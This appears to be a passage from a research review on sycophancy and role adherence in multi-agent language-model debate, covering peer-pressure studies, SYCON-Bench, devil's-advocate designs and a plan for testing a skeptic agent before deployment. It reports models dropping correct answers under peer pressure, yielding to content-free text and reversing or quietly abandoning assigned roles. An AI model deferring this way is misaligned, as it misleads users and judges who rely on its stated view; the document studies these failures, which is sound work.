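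Part of the reason is that the first three rows cover different questions for each model. The experiment included only questions on which copies of the same model disagreed, which left 1,040 for GPT-4o, 337 for Qwen and 141 for DeepSeek. The identical-pressure test used the same 14,055 cases for both models. Most were probably easy, since both had started with the right answer.

How often GPT-4o gives way depends heavily on the choice of questions. In the main experiment, when its stable answer was right and only one of four peers agreed with it, it gave way in 41.6% of cases. On different questions, again with one supporter among four peers, it abandoned 5.05% of its right answers. This difference is far larger than the one between GPT-4o and Qwen. A fair ranking would give every model the same questions, include a no-peer control and report hard and easy questions separately.

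### Deferring to reasons

Sycophancy means agreeing without a good reason, so what persuades an agent to change its answer also matters. The researchers had one peer present a wrong answer in four ways: alone, with an assertion that it was correct, with empty text that could accompany any answer, or with a specific but false argument. In one of the empty texts, the peer said that the option fitted the overall context and that there was "no clear reason to exclude it".

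| What the peer provided | GPT-4o adopted it | DeepSeek-V4-Flash adopted it | Qwen3-Plus adopted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Assertion that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Empty text | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Specific false argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

Compared with a bare assertion, the empty text made GPT-4o more likely to adopt the wrong answer, made DeepSeek less likely to, and made almost no difference to Qwen. GPT-4o's response is the best evidence of sycophancy in this experiment, because text without an argument gives an agent no reason to change its answer. However, this effect varied when the researchers changed the materials and the procedure. The specific false argument was the most persuasive for all three models. An agent that accepts this argument has misjudged it, but may still have considered it on its merits.

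These rates can't be used to rank the models. The researchers chose the 500 cases from questions on which GPT-4o had shown signs of being misled, so it was bound to look more suggestible than the others. The prompt also listed the right answer as the agent's previous answer, whatever the agent had actually said. In 193 of the 500 cases, GPT-4o had originally given the same wrong answer that the peer now proposed, so some of its apparent deference was a return to its own first answer.

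Telling agents to be more independent did not detectably improve their accuracy. The researchers instructed agents not to change an answer merely because others disagreed, and to look for a concrete error in it first. When they gave this instruction in the fifth of cases where agents seemed most likely to adopt a peer's answer, agents adopted fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. That effect may still be useful for an assigned opponent, which should keep its side even when its peers are right.

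### Holding an assigned stance

SYCON-Bench tests this kind of persistence directly. In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) assigned models a stance on each of 100 debate questions, such as whether hydroelectricity is a sustainable way to meet global energy demand. After the model's first reply, a simulated user wrote "I do not agree with your argument" and asked for its thoughts in about 250 words. The user repeated this message word for word three more times and never gave a reason. GPT-4o labelled each of the five replies as aligned with the stance, neutral or against it.

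The main score, *Turn of Flip*, is described as the average turn at which a model first leaves its stance. Some averages are below 1, which couldn't happen if the first reply were turn 1, so the score must count the replies before the first departure. A model that never leaves its stance scores 5. *Number of Flips* counts how often the model moves between aligned and non-aligned replies. Since a neutral reply counts as non-aligned, neither score distinguishes a model that drops its stance from one that adopts the opposite stance.

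| Family | Model | Replies before first departure | Flips per dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.83 | 2.63 |
| | Qwen2.5 14B | 3.65 | 1.03 |
| | Qwen2.5 72B | 4.90 | 0.02 |
| Llama | Llama 3.1 8B | 2.44 | 1.94 |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | 4.85 | 0.08 |
| Gemma | Gemma 2 9B | 3.25 | 1.03 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | 4.16 | 0.44 |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 4.85 | 0.08 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 4.67 | 0.08 |
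| | o3-mini | 4.97 | 0.01 |
| Claude | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.47 | 0.25 |

Models from the same family can differ more than models from different families. The smallest Qwen model had the lowest score and the largest came second, so the name "Qwen" is a poor guide to how well a model will hold its stance. Size and training for reasoning seem to matter more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet held its stance slightly less well than the best models, with a gap of half a reply. GPT-4o, which was also the judge, came fifth, and a bias in its own favour can't explain why other models scored higher.

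Much of Qwen2.5 7B's failure came before the user applied any pressure. Hong and colleagues report that when the model's first reply kept its assigned stance, its second reply also did so in 14.52% of cases. With at most 100 dialogues, only 9 out of 62 gives that percentage. In the other 38 dialogues, the model's first reply had already failed to adopt the stance. The Turn of Flip score counts these failures as giving way at once.

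The prompt's wording may be part of the cause. It introduces a debate and includes "Your stance is", followed by the claim, but then asks "What is your opinion on the following question?" It doesn't explicitly tell the model to defend the stance to the end, and a model could take the question as a request for its own view. Later replies could have the same problem, since the user keeps asking for "your thoughts".

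An alternative prompt supports this reading. Hong and colleagues gave the stance to a character called Andrew, told the model that it was Andrew and asked for his opinion. Compared with a prompt that described "you" in the same terms, this raised the score from 1.10 to 4.02 for Qwen2.5 7B, from 2.81 to 4.56 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 2.36 to 3.87 for Gemma. Asking the model to ignore the user's opinions worked much less well, and for Llama 3.1 8B it lowered the score to 1.76. Hong and colleagues took the idea from research on talking to oneself in the third person, which they link to greater objectivity. A simpler explanation is that asking for *Andrew's* opinion doesn't invite the model to give its own.

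Hong and colleagues also conclude that training models to follow instructions and suit human preferences increases sycophancy. Llama 3.1 8B kept its stance after the first objection in 94% of cases before such training and 45% after it. But the largest Qwen model improved from 89% to 100%, so the effect isn't universal. Models without this training also tended to repeat the same text from the second reply onwards, which would keep their stance the same even if they weren't resisting the objections.

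*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte et al., 2026), a later benchmark of sycophancy towards users, criticizes SYCON-Bench for treating every change of position as a failure. It applied SYCON-Bench's scoring to 55 conversations in which the user introduced valid new evidence. The scoring recorded a flip in 25, but the model judge used in *FIGS* found nothing wrong with 14 of those. This objection is serious when the model should be giving its honest view, but it matters much less for an advocate, whose role requires it to keep defending its side after the other side produces evidence.

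In the same test, the SYCON-Bench scoring found no flip in 30 conversations, but the judge used by Pulipaka and colleagues failed 9 of them because the assistant steadily accommodated the user without changing sides. This is more worrying for debates than the first result, because an advocate could similarly concede one point after another and still be labeled "aligned" every time. Counting concessions as well as flips would reveal this.

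SYCON-Bench is also too easy for the best models, several of which score close to the maximum of 5. Its simulated user repeats one sentence, whereas a debate opponent gives reasons and adapts them to the previous reply. *Measuring LLM Sycophancy under Sustained Multi-Turn Pressure* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses both limits with a simulated user who adapts its objections over as many as 25 turns, though its questions involve false assumptions and unethical requests, not assigned stances. For debaters, the test would need the equivalent of a no-peer control, in which the user asks for the model's thoughts again without disagreeing. If a model abandoned its stance just as often with that user, pressure from an opponent would not be the cause.

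## Angel, devil and judge: whether a faithful opponent improves the answer

An opponent that never gives way is useful only if it improves the final answer. The oldest evidence on this comes from a three-agent design in which one agent proposes an answer, another has to oppose it and a judge decides. Liang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, built it to fix a weakness of self-reflection, where a model reviews and revises its own answer. They found that once a model has settled on a wrong answer, reviewing it rarely produces a new idea, a problem they call "degeneration of thought".

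In one of the paper's puzzles, the model had to work out how many times a circle turns as it rolls once around another circle with three times its radius. Working alone, the model answered three, then reviewed its reasoning and answered three again. In the debate, the second agent objected that the trip around the large circle adds one more turn, and the judge accepted the correct answer, four.

### Opposition by instruction

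In this design, the first debater is prompted only to give its viewpoints, while the second debater's prompt includes "You disagree with the affirmative side's points." After each round, the judge ends the debate if it decides that the correct solution has emerged. If the debate hasn't ended after three rounds, the judge picks an answer from the transcript. Liang and colleagues call the first debater the devil and its opponent the angel, but later work swaps the names. Below, the devil is always the agent that has to object.

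The test used 200 arithmetic questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. GPT-3.5 got 26.0% right alone, 27.5% with self-reflection, 29.5% with a majority vote over several attempts and 37.0% with debate. Debate got 15 more questions right than voting. GPT-4 got 51.0% right without debate, so switching to a better model helped more than adding an opponent.

These questions suit a devil because the first answer is usually wrong. The debates also depended less on steady opposition than the design suggests. In one question, Alice walks up a hill at 1 m/s and down at 3 m/s, and the first debater gave her average speed as 2 m/s. The devil replied that the answer depends on the distance, which is false. But its objection moved the debate from simple averaging to the right answer, 1.5 m/s, which nobody then disputed. One flawed objection was enough, and further opposition would only have hindered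 the debate.

Liang and colleagues also varied how strongly the debaters had to disagree, using four instructions that ranged from full consensus to no consensus. Under the strictest instruction, the debaters obeyed almost perfectly, with measured disagreement of 0.988 on a scale from 0 to 1. But a more moderate instruction produced better translations of ambiguous Chinese sentences. Liang and colleagues suspect that constant disagreement makes debaters focus on winning.

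But both debaters received the instruction, so the first one also had to reject valid corrections. The result therefore doesn't show that a faithful devil does harm when its partner is free to concede. The levels are also unevenly spaced. The second calls for disagreement in most of the debate, while the third, the default, simply doesn't require full agreement.

### Turning the devil down

Smit and colleagues (2023), in *Should we be going MAD?*, compared this design with six other ways of prompting GPT-3.5, some with debate and some without. On MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam, the best version of the design scored 58%, the lowest of the seven methods. A single agent scored 60%, and the best method, which involved no debate, scored 65%. Averaged over all their datasets, the debate's final answers were less accurate than the first agent's initial answers. Smit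 and colleagues attribute this to the devil, which has to contradict the first agent even when that agent is right.

They then added the line "you should agree with the other agents X% of the time" to the devil's prompt. Raising X from 0 to 100 changed how often the agents agreed in the first round, and accuracy changed with it. On 376 medical exam questions, tuning X improved accuracy by about 15%. Setting X to 90 moved the design from worst to best of the seven methods on MedQA. The setting also worked with GPT-4 but transferred poorly to the open model Mixtral 8x7B.

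The record on MedQA slightly overstates the design's performance, because Smit and colleagues chose the setting on questions from the same dataset. It is also unclear how the instruction affects a devil that takes part in one debate at a time and can't keep count across them, though it probably works as a general request to be agreeable. The design improved at 90%, when the devil mostly stopped opposing and gave a second opinion with only occasional objections.

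On the arithmetic questions from Liang and colleagues, by contrast, more disagreement helped. Smit and colleagues explain that on counter-intuitive questions, a devil that objects strongly is more likely to steer the debate to the right answer. This evidence is thin. They used only 50 of the questions and gave two possible answers to each, so guessing would score 50%. The best versions of the seven methods scored between 48% and 56%.

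Both studies used models that developers replaced long ago, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. But the reason a compulsory objection can backfire doesn't depend on the model.

### What a compulsory objection costs

A simple model shows when a devil pays off. Let $p$ be the probability that the first answer is right. The devil always objects and proposes a different answer, which is right with probability $q$ when the first one is wrong. If one of the two answers is right, the judge picks it with probability $j$. The debate's accuracy is then

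$$A = j\,\big(p + (1-p)\,q\big),$$

and the devil improves on the first answer only if

$$j > \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,q}.$$

The table uses invented values, with $q$ at 50% and $j$ at 80%.

| First answer right | Accuracy after the debate | Judge accuracy needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 52% | 46% |
| 60% | 64% | 75% |
| 90% | 76% | 95% |

The devil is worthwhile even with a poor judge when the first answer is usually wrong. If the first answer is usually right, the devil has few errors to fix, and the judge may reject a correct answer in any debate. This fits the difference between the arithmetic and medical questions. With only two options, an objection to a wrong answer must name the right one, so $q$ is 100% and the devil helps whenever the judge is more accurate than the first debater.

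Suppose the devil objects only when the first answer is wrong. In the last row of the table, accuracy would rise to 94%, because the judge could no longer reject correct answers. But this devil would agree with the first debater in 90 of 100 debates, and by the definition of role adherence used so far, it would have abandoned its role in all 90.

That devil would need to know which answers are wrong. If its objections were unrelated to whether the first answer was right, accuracy would change linearly with how often it objected, and the best setting would be always or never. A moderate setting can be best only if the devil is somewhat selective, or if the instruction also changes how well it argues. Where a weaker judge supervises debaters that might deceive it, relying on the devil to choose when to object would defeat the purpose of having a devil.

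### The same roles with other models

Later results with the design are mixed. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), which compares debate methods on text and image tasks, includes an adversarial design, Div-MAD, that appears to be the one from Liang and colleagues. With weaker models such as Llama 3.1 8B, Div-MAD often did worse than other methods and sometimes worse than a single agent. Ordinary debate among peers beat a single agent on most datasets. The paper attributes the difference to "divergent noise", conflicting arguments that derail the reasoning, but a weak judge would produce the same result.

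*Dynamic Role Assignment for Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) ran the design with one model in all three roles. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, MathVision contains competition problems with diagrams, and RealWorldQA contains questions about photographs of everyday scenes.

| Model | GPQA: alone, debate | MathVision: alone, debate | RealWorldQA: alone, debate |
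|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 44.4%, 54.2% | 30.5%, 38.4% | 63.6%, 63.4% |
| Pixtral Large (Mistral) | 43.1%, 44.6% | 32.1%, 31.1% | 70.3%, 62.2% |

Claude fits the simple model well. Debate raised its accuracy by eight to ten points where its first answers were mostly wrong and made no difference where they were mostly right. Pixtral lost the most where it had been most accurate, but debate barely helped it on GPQA, where it had plenty of errors to correct. Zhang, Kim and colleagues suggest that Pixtral reasons less consistently when it has to play a role. It might also be a poor judge, or a devil that agrees too readily. The paper reports only final accuracy, which isn't enough to tell these causes apart.

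### Choosing a model for each role

Their remedy, Meta-Debate, assigns models to roles separately for each question. Claude, Pixtral and Amazon's Nova Premier each write a trial response for every role, and all three score the responses from 1 to 5. The model with the highest average score for a role gets that role, so one model can win several. The table gives accuracy on the 448 GPQA questions for the three-role design and for DMAD, a debate in which the "roles" are three different reasoning methods.

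| Who plays the roles | Proposer, devil and judge | DMAD |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, the best single model | 54.24% | 58.93% |
| Best of three random assignments | 55.58% | 60.27% |
| Meta-Debate | 59.15% | 66.29% |

The gains over Claude are 4.9 and 7.4 points, or 22 and 33 questions. The largest relative gain in the GPQA results is about 33%, over using Pixtral in all roles, whereas the abstract claims improvements of up to 74.8%.

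Meta-Debate comes close to measuring role adherence. In one example, a candidate for the devil's role agreed with the first debater and scored 2 because it "fails to serve as Negative side", while another candidate that found the error scored 5. However, these scores were used to choose a candidate for the role, and Zhang, Kim and colleagues don't report whether the winner opposed the first debater in the debate itself.

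The auditions also select for correct answers, since the printed criteria for the proposer are accuracy and technical depth. Part of the gain may therefore come from choosing the best of three answers before the debate begins. Submitting the winning proposer's answer without a debate would measure that part. The devil's criteria could conflict when the first answer is correct, because one candidate would be right and another would fit the role. In the printed example, the first answer was wrong, so the better devil was also the more accurate one.

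### Speaking last

The order in which agents read the answers matters too. *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) discusses "role allocation", but its agents have no assigned sides. Ten copies of one model answer a question, read all the answers in a set order and answer again. In the Truth Last condition, the researchers put the correct answers at the end.

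Changing the positions of the answers, without changing their wording, raised the small model Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on logical deduction from 41.2% to 64.0%. The largest gain was 24.4 points, for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on questions about geometric shapes. GPT-4o-mini gained 3.2 points on logical deduction.

Truth Last requires knowing the right answer, so it can't be used in practice. The practical version puts the majority's answer last. Its gains over ordinary debate reached 9.6 points, but it sometimes scored lower than a majority vote without debate. On logical deduction, Qwen2.5-3B scored 50.0% with the reordered debate and 54.0% with the vote. This version would also weaken a lone dissenter, because it gives the majority the most influential position. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues measured accuracy and how far the agents agreed, but they assigned no adversarial roles, so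 they couldn't measure adherence to them.

When GPT-4 played all three roles for Liang and colleagues, the judge chose the devil's answer in 124 cases and the first debater's in 67. They suggest that the devil was correcting mistakes. But the devil always speaks second in this design, so the judge may also have favoured the latest argument. Judges that read a transcript could be as sensitive to order as agents that read a list. Running the same debates with the order swapped would test this.

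### Better models or better debates

*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) tested teams of models on puzzles in which each character always tells the truth, always lies or can do either. The models discussed the characters one by one and revised their answers. On puzzles with four characters, the share of fully correct team answers rose from 17% before the debate to 69% after it.

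The models' initial ability predicted the result much better than the debate format did. In a regression over 745 results, a team whose initial accuracy was 10 points higher finished about 6 points higher, other things being equal. A second pass through the puzzle made no significant difference, nor did showing the agents one another's confidence or letting them choose the order in which they discussed the puzzle's characters. Because this was the order of the characters, the result doesn't contradict Truth Last. Larger teams did better, but the added agent was the strongest model available, which again suggests that ability mattered.

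None of these agents had to oppose anyone, so the study can't show whether a devil would have helped. Its results suggest that one might help when the majority is wrong. The most valuable event in a debate was an agent leaving a wrong majority for the right answer, and it was rare. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 34.4% of cases when the majority was wrong, and the weaker Flash-Lite in as few as 3.6%. But a committed opponent can also mislead a group if it argues well for a wrong answer.

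Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, found a similar need for dissent that persists through the debate. Agents that started in the minority with the right answer lost to the majority in 13.5% of debates and changed the group's answer in 5.8%. On ethical questions, the figures were 28.8% and 1.9%. Yet giving agents explicit roles had no detectable effect in comparisons of set-ups on the same questions. Access to retrieved evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on questions that require combining several facts.

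The result for roles could mean that roles don't help, or that the agents didn't follow the ones they were assigned. The same uncertainty applies to the "peacemaker" and "troublemaker" prompts.

### Assigned and authentic dissent

*Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared human groups in which one member really held a minority view with groups in which one member played devil's advocate. Authentic dissent led to more and better solutions than any of the three versions of role-play tested. People may take an objection less seriously when they know it was assigned, and a person who believes an objection may pursue it differently. It is uncertain how far either reason applies to language models, which may not be told that an opponent's side was assigned. Still, the study is a good reason to doubt that assigned opposition, even when faithful, can replace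 real disagreement.

For a language model, the nearest equivalent of authentic dissent is reaching a different answer before reading any other agent's. This kind of disagreement may have helped on the puzzles. When a team began without a clear majority, its final accuracy was about 8.5 points higher than the regression otherwise predicted. Wu and colleagues conclude that some early disagreement promotes effective deliberation. However, their system called in a stronger model, such as GPT-5, to break ties. Teams that began divided may have needed it more often, so the tie-breaker could explain part of the gain.

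To compare authentic and assigned dissent directly, researchers could collect cases in which an agent independently objects to a first answer, then instruct another copy of the same model to defend the same objection. If the judge didn't know which dissenter was assigned, any difference in results would have to come from the arguments. Telling the judge in half of the debates would show whether knowing this also affects the results.

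### The missing experiment

No study described here varies how faithfully a model keeps its role while holding the model and the role fixed. Liang and colleagues and Smit and colleagues come closest, because they measured how much the agents disagreed. But they varied disagreement by changing the instruction, which also changed the role. A devil told to agree 90% of the time is faithful when it does so, and its accuracy is therefore not evidence of what happens when a devil told to object fails to.

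Sorting existing debates by whether the devil kept its role wouldn't settle the question either, because devils probably concede most often in debates that would have produced a good answer anyway.

The experiment would have to assign adherence to the role at random. Researchers could give one model a single devil's prompt and have it write many replies to each of a set of first answers. They could then sort the replies into those that oppose the first answer and those that concede, and pass one of each kind to the same judge in otherwise identical debates. For some questions, the model might only ever oppose or only ever concede, and the researchers would have to leave those questions out or write the missing reply themselves. The paired replies should also be similar in length and quality, or the judge may respond to those differences instead.

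Debate research has few comparisons of this kind. Motger and colleagues found that the field had settled on its standard design "by convention rather than systematic comparison". A first experiment should report results separately for right and wrong first answers. If the simple model above is correct, a faithful devil lowers accuracy when the first answer is right and raises it when the first answer is wrong. These effects could nearly cancel in an overall average, even if both are large. The result would also depend on how the system reaches its decision, since a median of several scores can stay the same when one advocate drops its role.

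## Testing a model for an opposing role before deployment

A team about to deploy a debate system needs a smaller experiment than that one. The team has to find out whether a particular model keeps a particular role on the team's own material, and whether the system's decisions get worse when the model drops the role.

Suppose a drug company wants to choose a model to play the skeptic in a three-agent review of clinical study reports. An advocate argues that the data support a report's conclusions, and the skeptic argues that they don't. After four rounds, a judge accepts the report or returns it to its authors. *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) used the same three roles to grade student essays.

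### Whether the role needs its own test

In regulated fields such as pharmaceutical research, companies must validate their software by showing that it consistently does its job. Dietrich argues that for systems with opposing agents, this evidence must include role adherence. Otherwise, a system could pass because it is accurate, or because the test cases are easy, even if its opposing agent drops its role whenever the facts are against it. In his data, testing only easier cases would have nearly doubled Claude's measured adherence. With the Symmetric Prompt, Claude kept the charitable role in 39% of its English texts, but in 77% (58 of 75) of those it scored 0 or higher for factual quality.

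Dietrich presents his drift metrics as a way to validate a system without having people annotate every text. But the classifier behind those metrics is also software, so people still have to check a sample of its labels. Dietrich doesn't discuss what a regulator would accept as evidence.

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied seven popular frameworks on more than 200 tasks and sorted the failures into a taxonomy called MAST. Only 1.5% of the recorded failures involved an agent disobeying its role. This is a share of failures, not of runs, so it doesn't measure how often agents kept their roles or show that a role test is unnecessary.

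The agents in these frameworks also cooperate. In ChatDev, for example, they play the staff of a software company working on the same program. The role, the facts and the model's training to be helpful rarely conflict there, so an agent has little reason to leave its role. If a reviewer approves bad code, an annotator might record it as a different kind of failure, such as disobeying the task specification.

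*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out another limit, which is that the systems behind MAST share a workspace and an orchestrator, a program that directs all the agents. The paper's own taxonomy covers agents that represent different parties and hold private information, and it includes a more severe form of role disobedience. But most debate systems have an orchestrator, so the conflict between their agents' roles is the more important difference from the MAST systems.

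### Writing the role as behaviour

"Be skeptical" is too vague to score. The company could instead require the skeptic to:

- recommend in every message that the report go back to its authors
- make at least one objection and cite the passage or table it concerns
- quote the report accurately
- withdraw an objection if the advocate refutes it, then raise the next strongest one without changing its recommendation

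The prompt should also say what takes priority in a conflict. Here, accuracy about the report comes first, then the role, then the model's own opinion of the report. Without this ranking, testers can't tell whether a skeptic that accepts a sound report has failed or followed its instructions. TRUST's prompts had this ambiguity. The prompt should also say that the judge knows the side was assigned, so the model has less reason to treat its argument as a sincere verdict.

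Each requirement needs its own score. Keramati and colleagues had a model rate each argument from 1 to 3 on instruction following, justification and use of evidence. They added up the ratings but set the total to 0 for any severe failure, such as invented evidence or a breach of the role. A reader can't tell from a total of 0 whether a skeptic made up a quotation or broke its role by praising the essay.

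### Choosing the reports

A third of the reports should contain a serious flaw, a third should be sound, and a third should be ones on which experts disagree. The evidence then supports the skeptic's role in the first group, opposes it in the second and does neither clearly in the third. The company's statisticians should sort the reports before any agent reads them. Sorting them by the skeptic's own assessment would make the result partly circular, as in Dietrich's breakdown by Logos score.

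The statisticians can create flawed reports by planting errors in sound ones. For instance, they could rewrite a conclusion to say that side effects were no more common than with a placebo when the table shows twice as many. If both versions of a report go into the test, they don't count as two independent items, because a model will probably treat them alike.

### How many reports

Suppose one model keeps the role in 45% of texts and another in 60%. This is close to the gap between Claude and Mistral on English statements with Perplexity's fact-checks. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each model needs about

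$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.2475 + 0.24)}{0.0225} \approx 170$$

independent reports. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, automates calculations of this kind.

That figure assumes one run per report. As with Dietrich's statements, repeated runs on one report provide less evidence than runs on new ones. The design effect measures how much this repetition inflates the number of runs needed. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Kish's work on surveys in 1965. With $m$ runs per report and a correlation of $\rho$ between runs on the same report, it is

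$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + (m-1)\rho = 1 + (5-1) \times 0.8 = 4.2.$$

The company would therefore need 170 × 4.2 = 714 runs for each model, or about 143 reports with five runs each. The table shows other choices at the same correlation.

| Runs per report | Design effect | Reports needed | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 170 | 170 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 153 | 306 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 143 | 714 |
| 10 | 8.2 | 140 | 1,394 |

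Increasing the runs per report from one to five reduces the number of reports needed by 27 but adds 544 runs in total. Even unlimited runs wouldn't reduce the number of reports below 136 (170 × 0.8), because extra runs average out the randomness in a model's responses to one report but don't show how it would respond to others. With five runs on each of 30 items, as in Dietrich's study, the chance of detecting this gap would be only about one in four.

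A correlation of 0.8 is realistic, at least for programming. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 0.3 for most models, the same as for Dietrich's advocates. The correlation between runs ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.744. On average, a model got the same result in all five runs on about 80% of the problems. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence intervals by 14% for the median model and 23% at most.

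Arguments may vary more between runs than programs do, so the company should first run the skeptic two or three times on some of the reports to get its own estimate of the correlation between runs. It shouldn't lower the temperature to get steadier results. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns that this changes the model's behaviour and can make the overall estimate less precise. Steadier runs also make repetition less useful. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, used a temperature of 0, and its runs hardly varied, so treating its 6,750 runs on 225 items as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

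Repetition can still save money if the reports are expensive to prepare. If $c_p$ is the cost of preparing a report and $c_g$ the cost of a run, the formula from Zhou and colleagues gives the most economical number of runs per report as

$$R^* = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\rho} \times \frac{c_p}{c_g}}.$$

At a correlation of 0.8, the best number of runs per report is five if preparing a report costs as much as 100 runs, and one if it costs as much as four runs. The first case may be more realistic, since statisticians have to check every report.

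The company could save more by giving both models the same reports and comparing them report by report, as Miller recommends. By his formula, this would halve the number of reports needed if the models' scores had equal variance and a correlation of 0.5. But Claude and Mistral did worst on different kinds of English statements, so the company shouldn't count on this saving until it has measured the correlation.

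The total of 143 is also too small for comparisons within each group of reports. With 48 sound reports and five runs on each, the company could reliably detect a gap between two models only if it were about 26 points or more. Even if a skeptic never argued for acceptance when run once on each of the 48, it might still do so on as many as 6% of all sound reports. If sound reports matter most, the test should include more of them.

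### Running the skeptic and labelling its messages

The skeptic should first assess each report alone, then debate the actual advocate for all four rounds. Shorter tests could miss failures like echoing, which usually began late in the conversation. If the skeptic concedes only in the third round, the company can compare this with a no-peer control, in which the skeptic writes four messages without receiving replies. Live debates cost more than solo runs, so one debate on each of 170 reports is probably better value than five debates on each of 143.

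A classifier from a model family not used in the system should then label every message as refusing, abandoning, reversing or keeping the role. Its input should leave out the assigned side, the round and which model wrote the message. Keramati and colleagues gave their evaluator the agent's instructions, which helps when checking detailed rules but could bias its judgement of which side a text argues. The evaluator was also an OpenAI model, like the agents it rated.

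Two people should each label about 100 of the messages that the classifier labeled, including enough of each type of failure to check the classifier on it. If the classifier agrees with them on 90, its true rate of agreement is probably between 83% and 94%. If the two people often disagree with each other, the role description is probably too vague.

How well a model judges whether a speaker stays in role depends on the role. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a Llama model judged whether simulated people stayed true to their descriptions. It agreed with human raters in 90% of cases for students, 88% for therapy patients and 75% for partners in casual conversation. Pairs of human raters agreed with each other in only 71% to 75% of cases.

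Repeating a rating with the same classifier adds little information. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings from the same model were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings on one benchmark. Labels from a different developer's model would be more useful.

The probabilities a model assigns to the words it writes are easier to collect, but they seem to predict a skeptic's severe failures poorly. Keramati and colleagues tested signals based on these probabilities. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best signal scored 0.85 and 0.76 for the advocate on two sets of essays, but only 0.64 and 0.63 for the skeptic.

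The table gives invented results for a candidate, Model A.

| Reports | Kept role | Refused | Abandoned | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 flawed | 78% | 0% | 10% | 12% |
| 47 disputed | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |
| 48 sound | 40% | 1% | 19% | 40% |

The overall adherence rate of 63% would not show most of this. Software can often detect a refusal and retry, but a reversal looks like any other argument and leaves the judge with two cases for acceptance. The 12% of reversals on flawed reports are the most worrying, because the skeptic probably missed the flaw and then helped the advocate.

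### Measuring the effect on decisions

To find out whether these failures matter, the company should replace the skeptic and keep the same advocate and judge. Suppose the replacement, Model B, keeps the role almost every time (this result is also invented).

| Skeptic | Flawed reports returned | Sound reports returned | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 32 of 48 | 4 of 48 | 76 of 96 |
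| Model B | 40 of 48 | 12 of 48 | 76 of 96 |

The system is equally accurate with either model, but it accepts 16 flawed reports with Model A and 8 with Model B. A drug company would probably prefer Model B, even though the system then sends back more sound reports. The company should also run the system without a skeptic. If the judge still returned 40 flawed reports, Model B would only add delays.

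This comparison shows which model to deploy, but not whether role adherence or argument quality caused the difference, because swapping models changes both.

The company should repeat the test whenever a developer updates the model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a suitable method. The method compares responses to the same questions before and after a change, and compares two samples from an unchanged model to measure ordinary variation.

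### What developers' figures can show

A system card, the report on capabilities and safety that a developer publishes with a model, would be a natural place to report how reliably the model keeps an assigned role. Dietrich cites no such figures for the models he tested. Anthropic's even-handedness scores are related, but they don't show whether a model will keep arguing one side against an opponent.

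If a card does include such a figure, buyers should check whether it counts topics or individual runs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) discusses a developer's card that reported failures on 4 of 328 prompts. The developer had sampled five responses to each prompt, but readers can't work out how many of the 1,640 responses failed. Similarly, a model that "kept its role on 95% of topics" might have done so in every run or in only one run per topic. The developer's prompt and opponents would also differ from the buyer's, so a good score is a reason to shortlist a model but can't replace the buyer's own test.

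### When the model fails

Revising the prompt is the easiest remedy, especially if the skeptic refuses or seems to confuse the priority of its instructions. The evidence for it is encouraging but weak. Claude kept its role in TRUST more often with the revised prompt, but the set-up had changed too. Cemri and colleagues report a 9.4% gain in ChatDev's task success after changing its roles and workflow, which shows that better role descriptions can help a cooperative system, but not that they keep an opponent in its role. If the skeptic starts to sound like the advocate late in a debate, the `role` field that reduced echoing is also worth trying. The company should test any new prompt on reports it didn't use to write it.

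If the skeptic fails mainly on sound reports, the company could redefine the role so that the skeptic doesn't have to deny facts. The skeptic might give the three strongest objections that the data support, rank them by seriousness and make no recommendation. It could then truthfully say that a sound study was small or had a short follow-up. Much like this, Keramati and colleagues' skeptic points out an essay's shortcomings but doesn't score it.

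No controlled test has compared how well models adhere to the two kinds of role. TRUST's revised prompt already moved toward a milder role, but Claude still never defended a statement that it scored −1. The milder role also gives the judge less information, because the skeptic no longer has to make the full case for returning the report.

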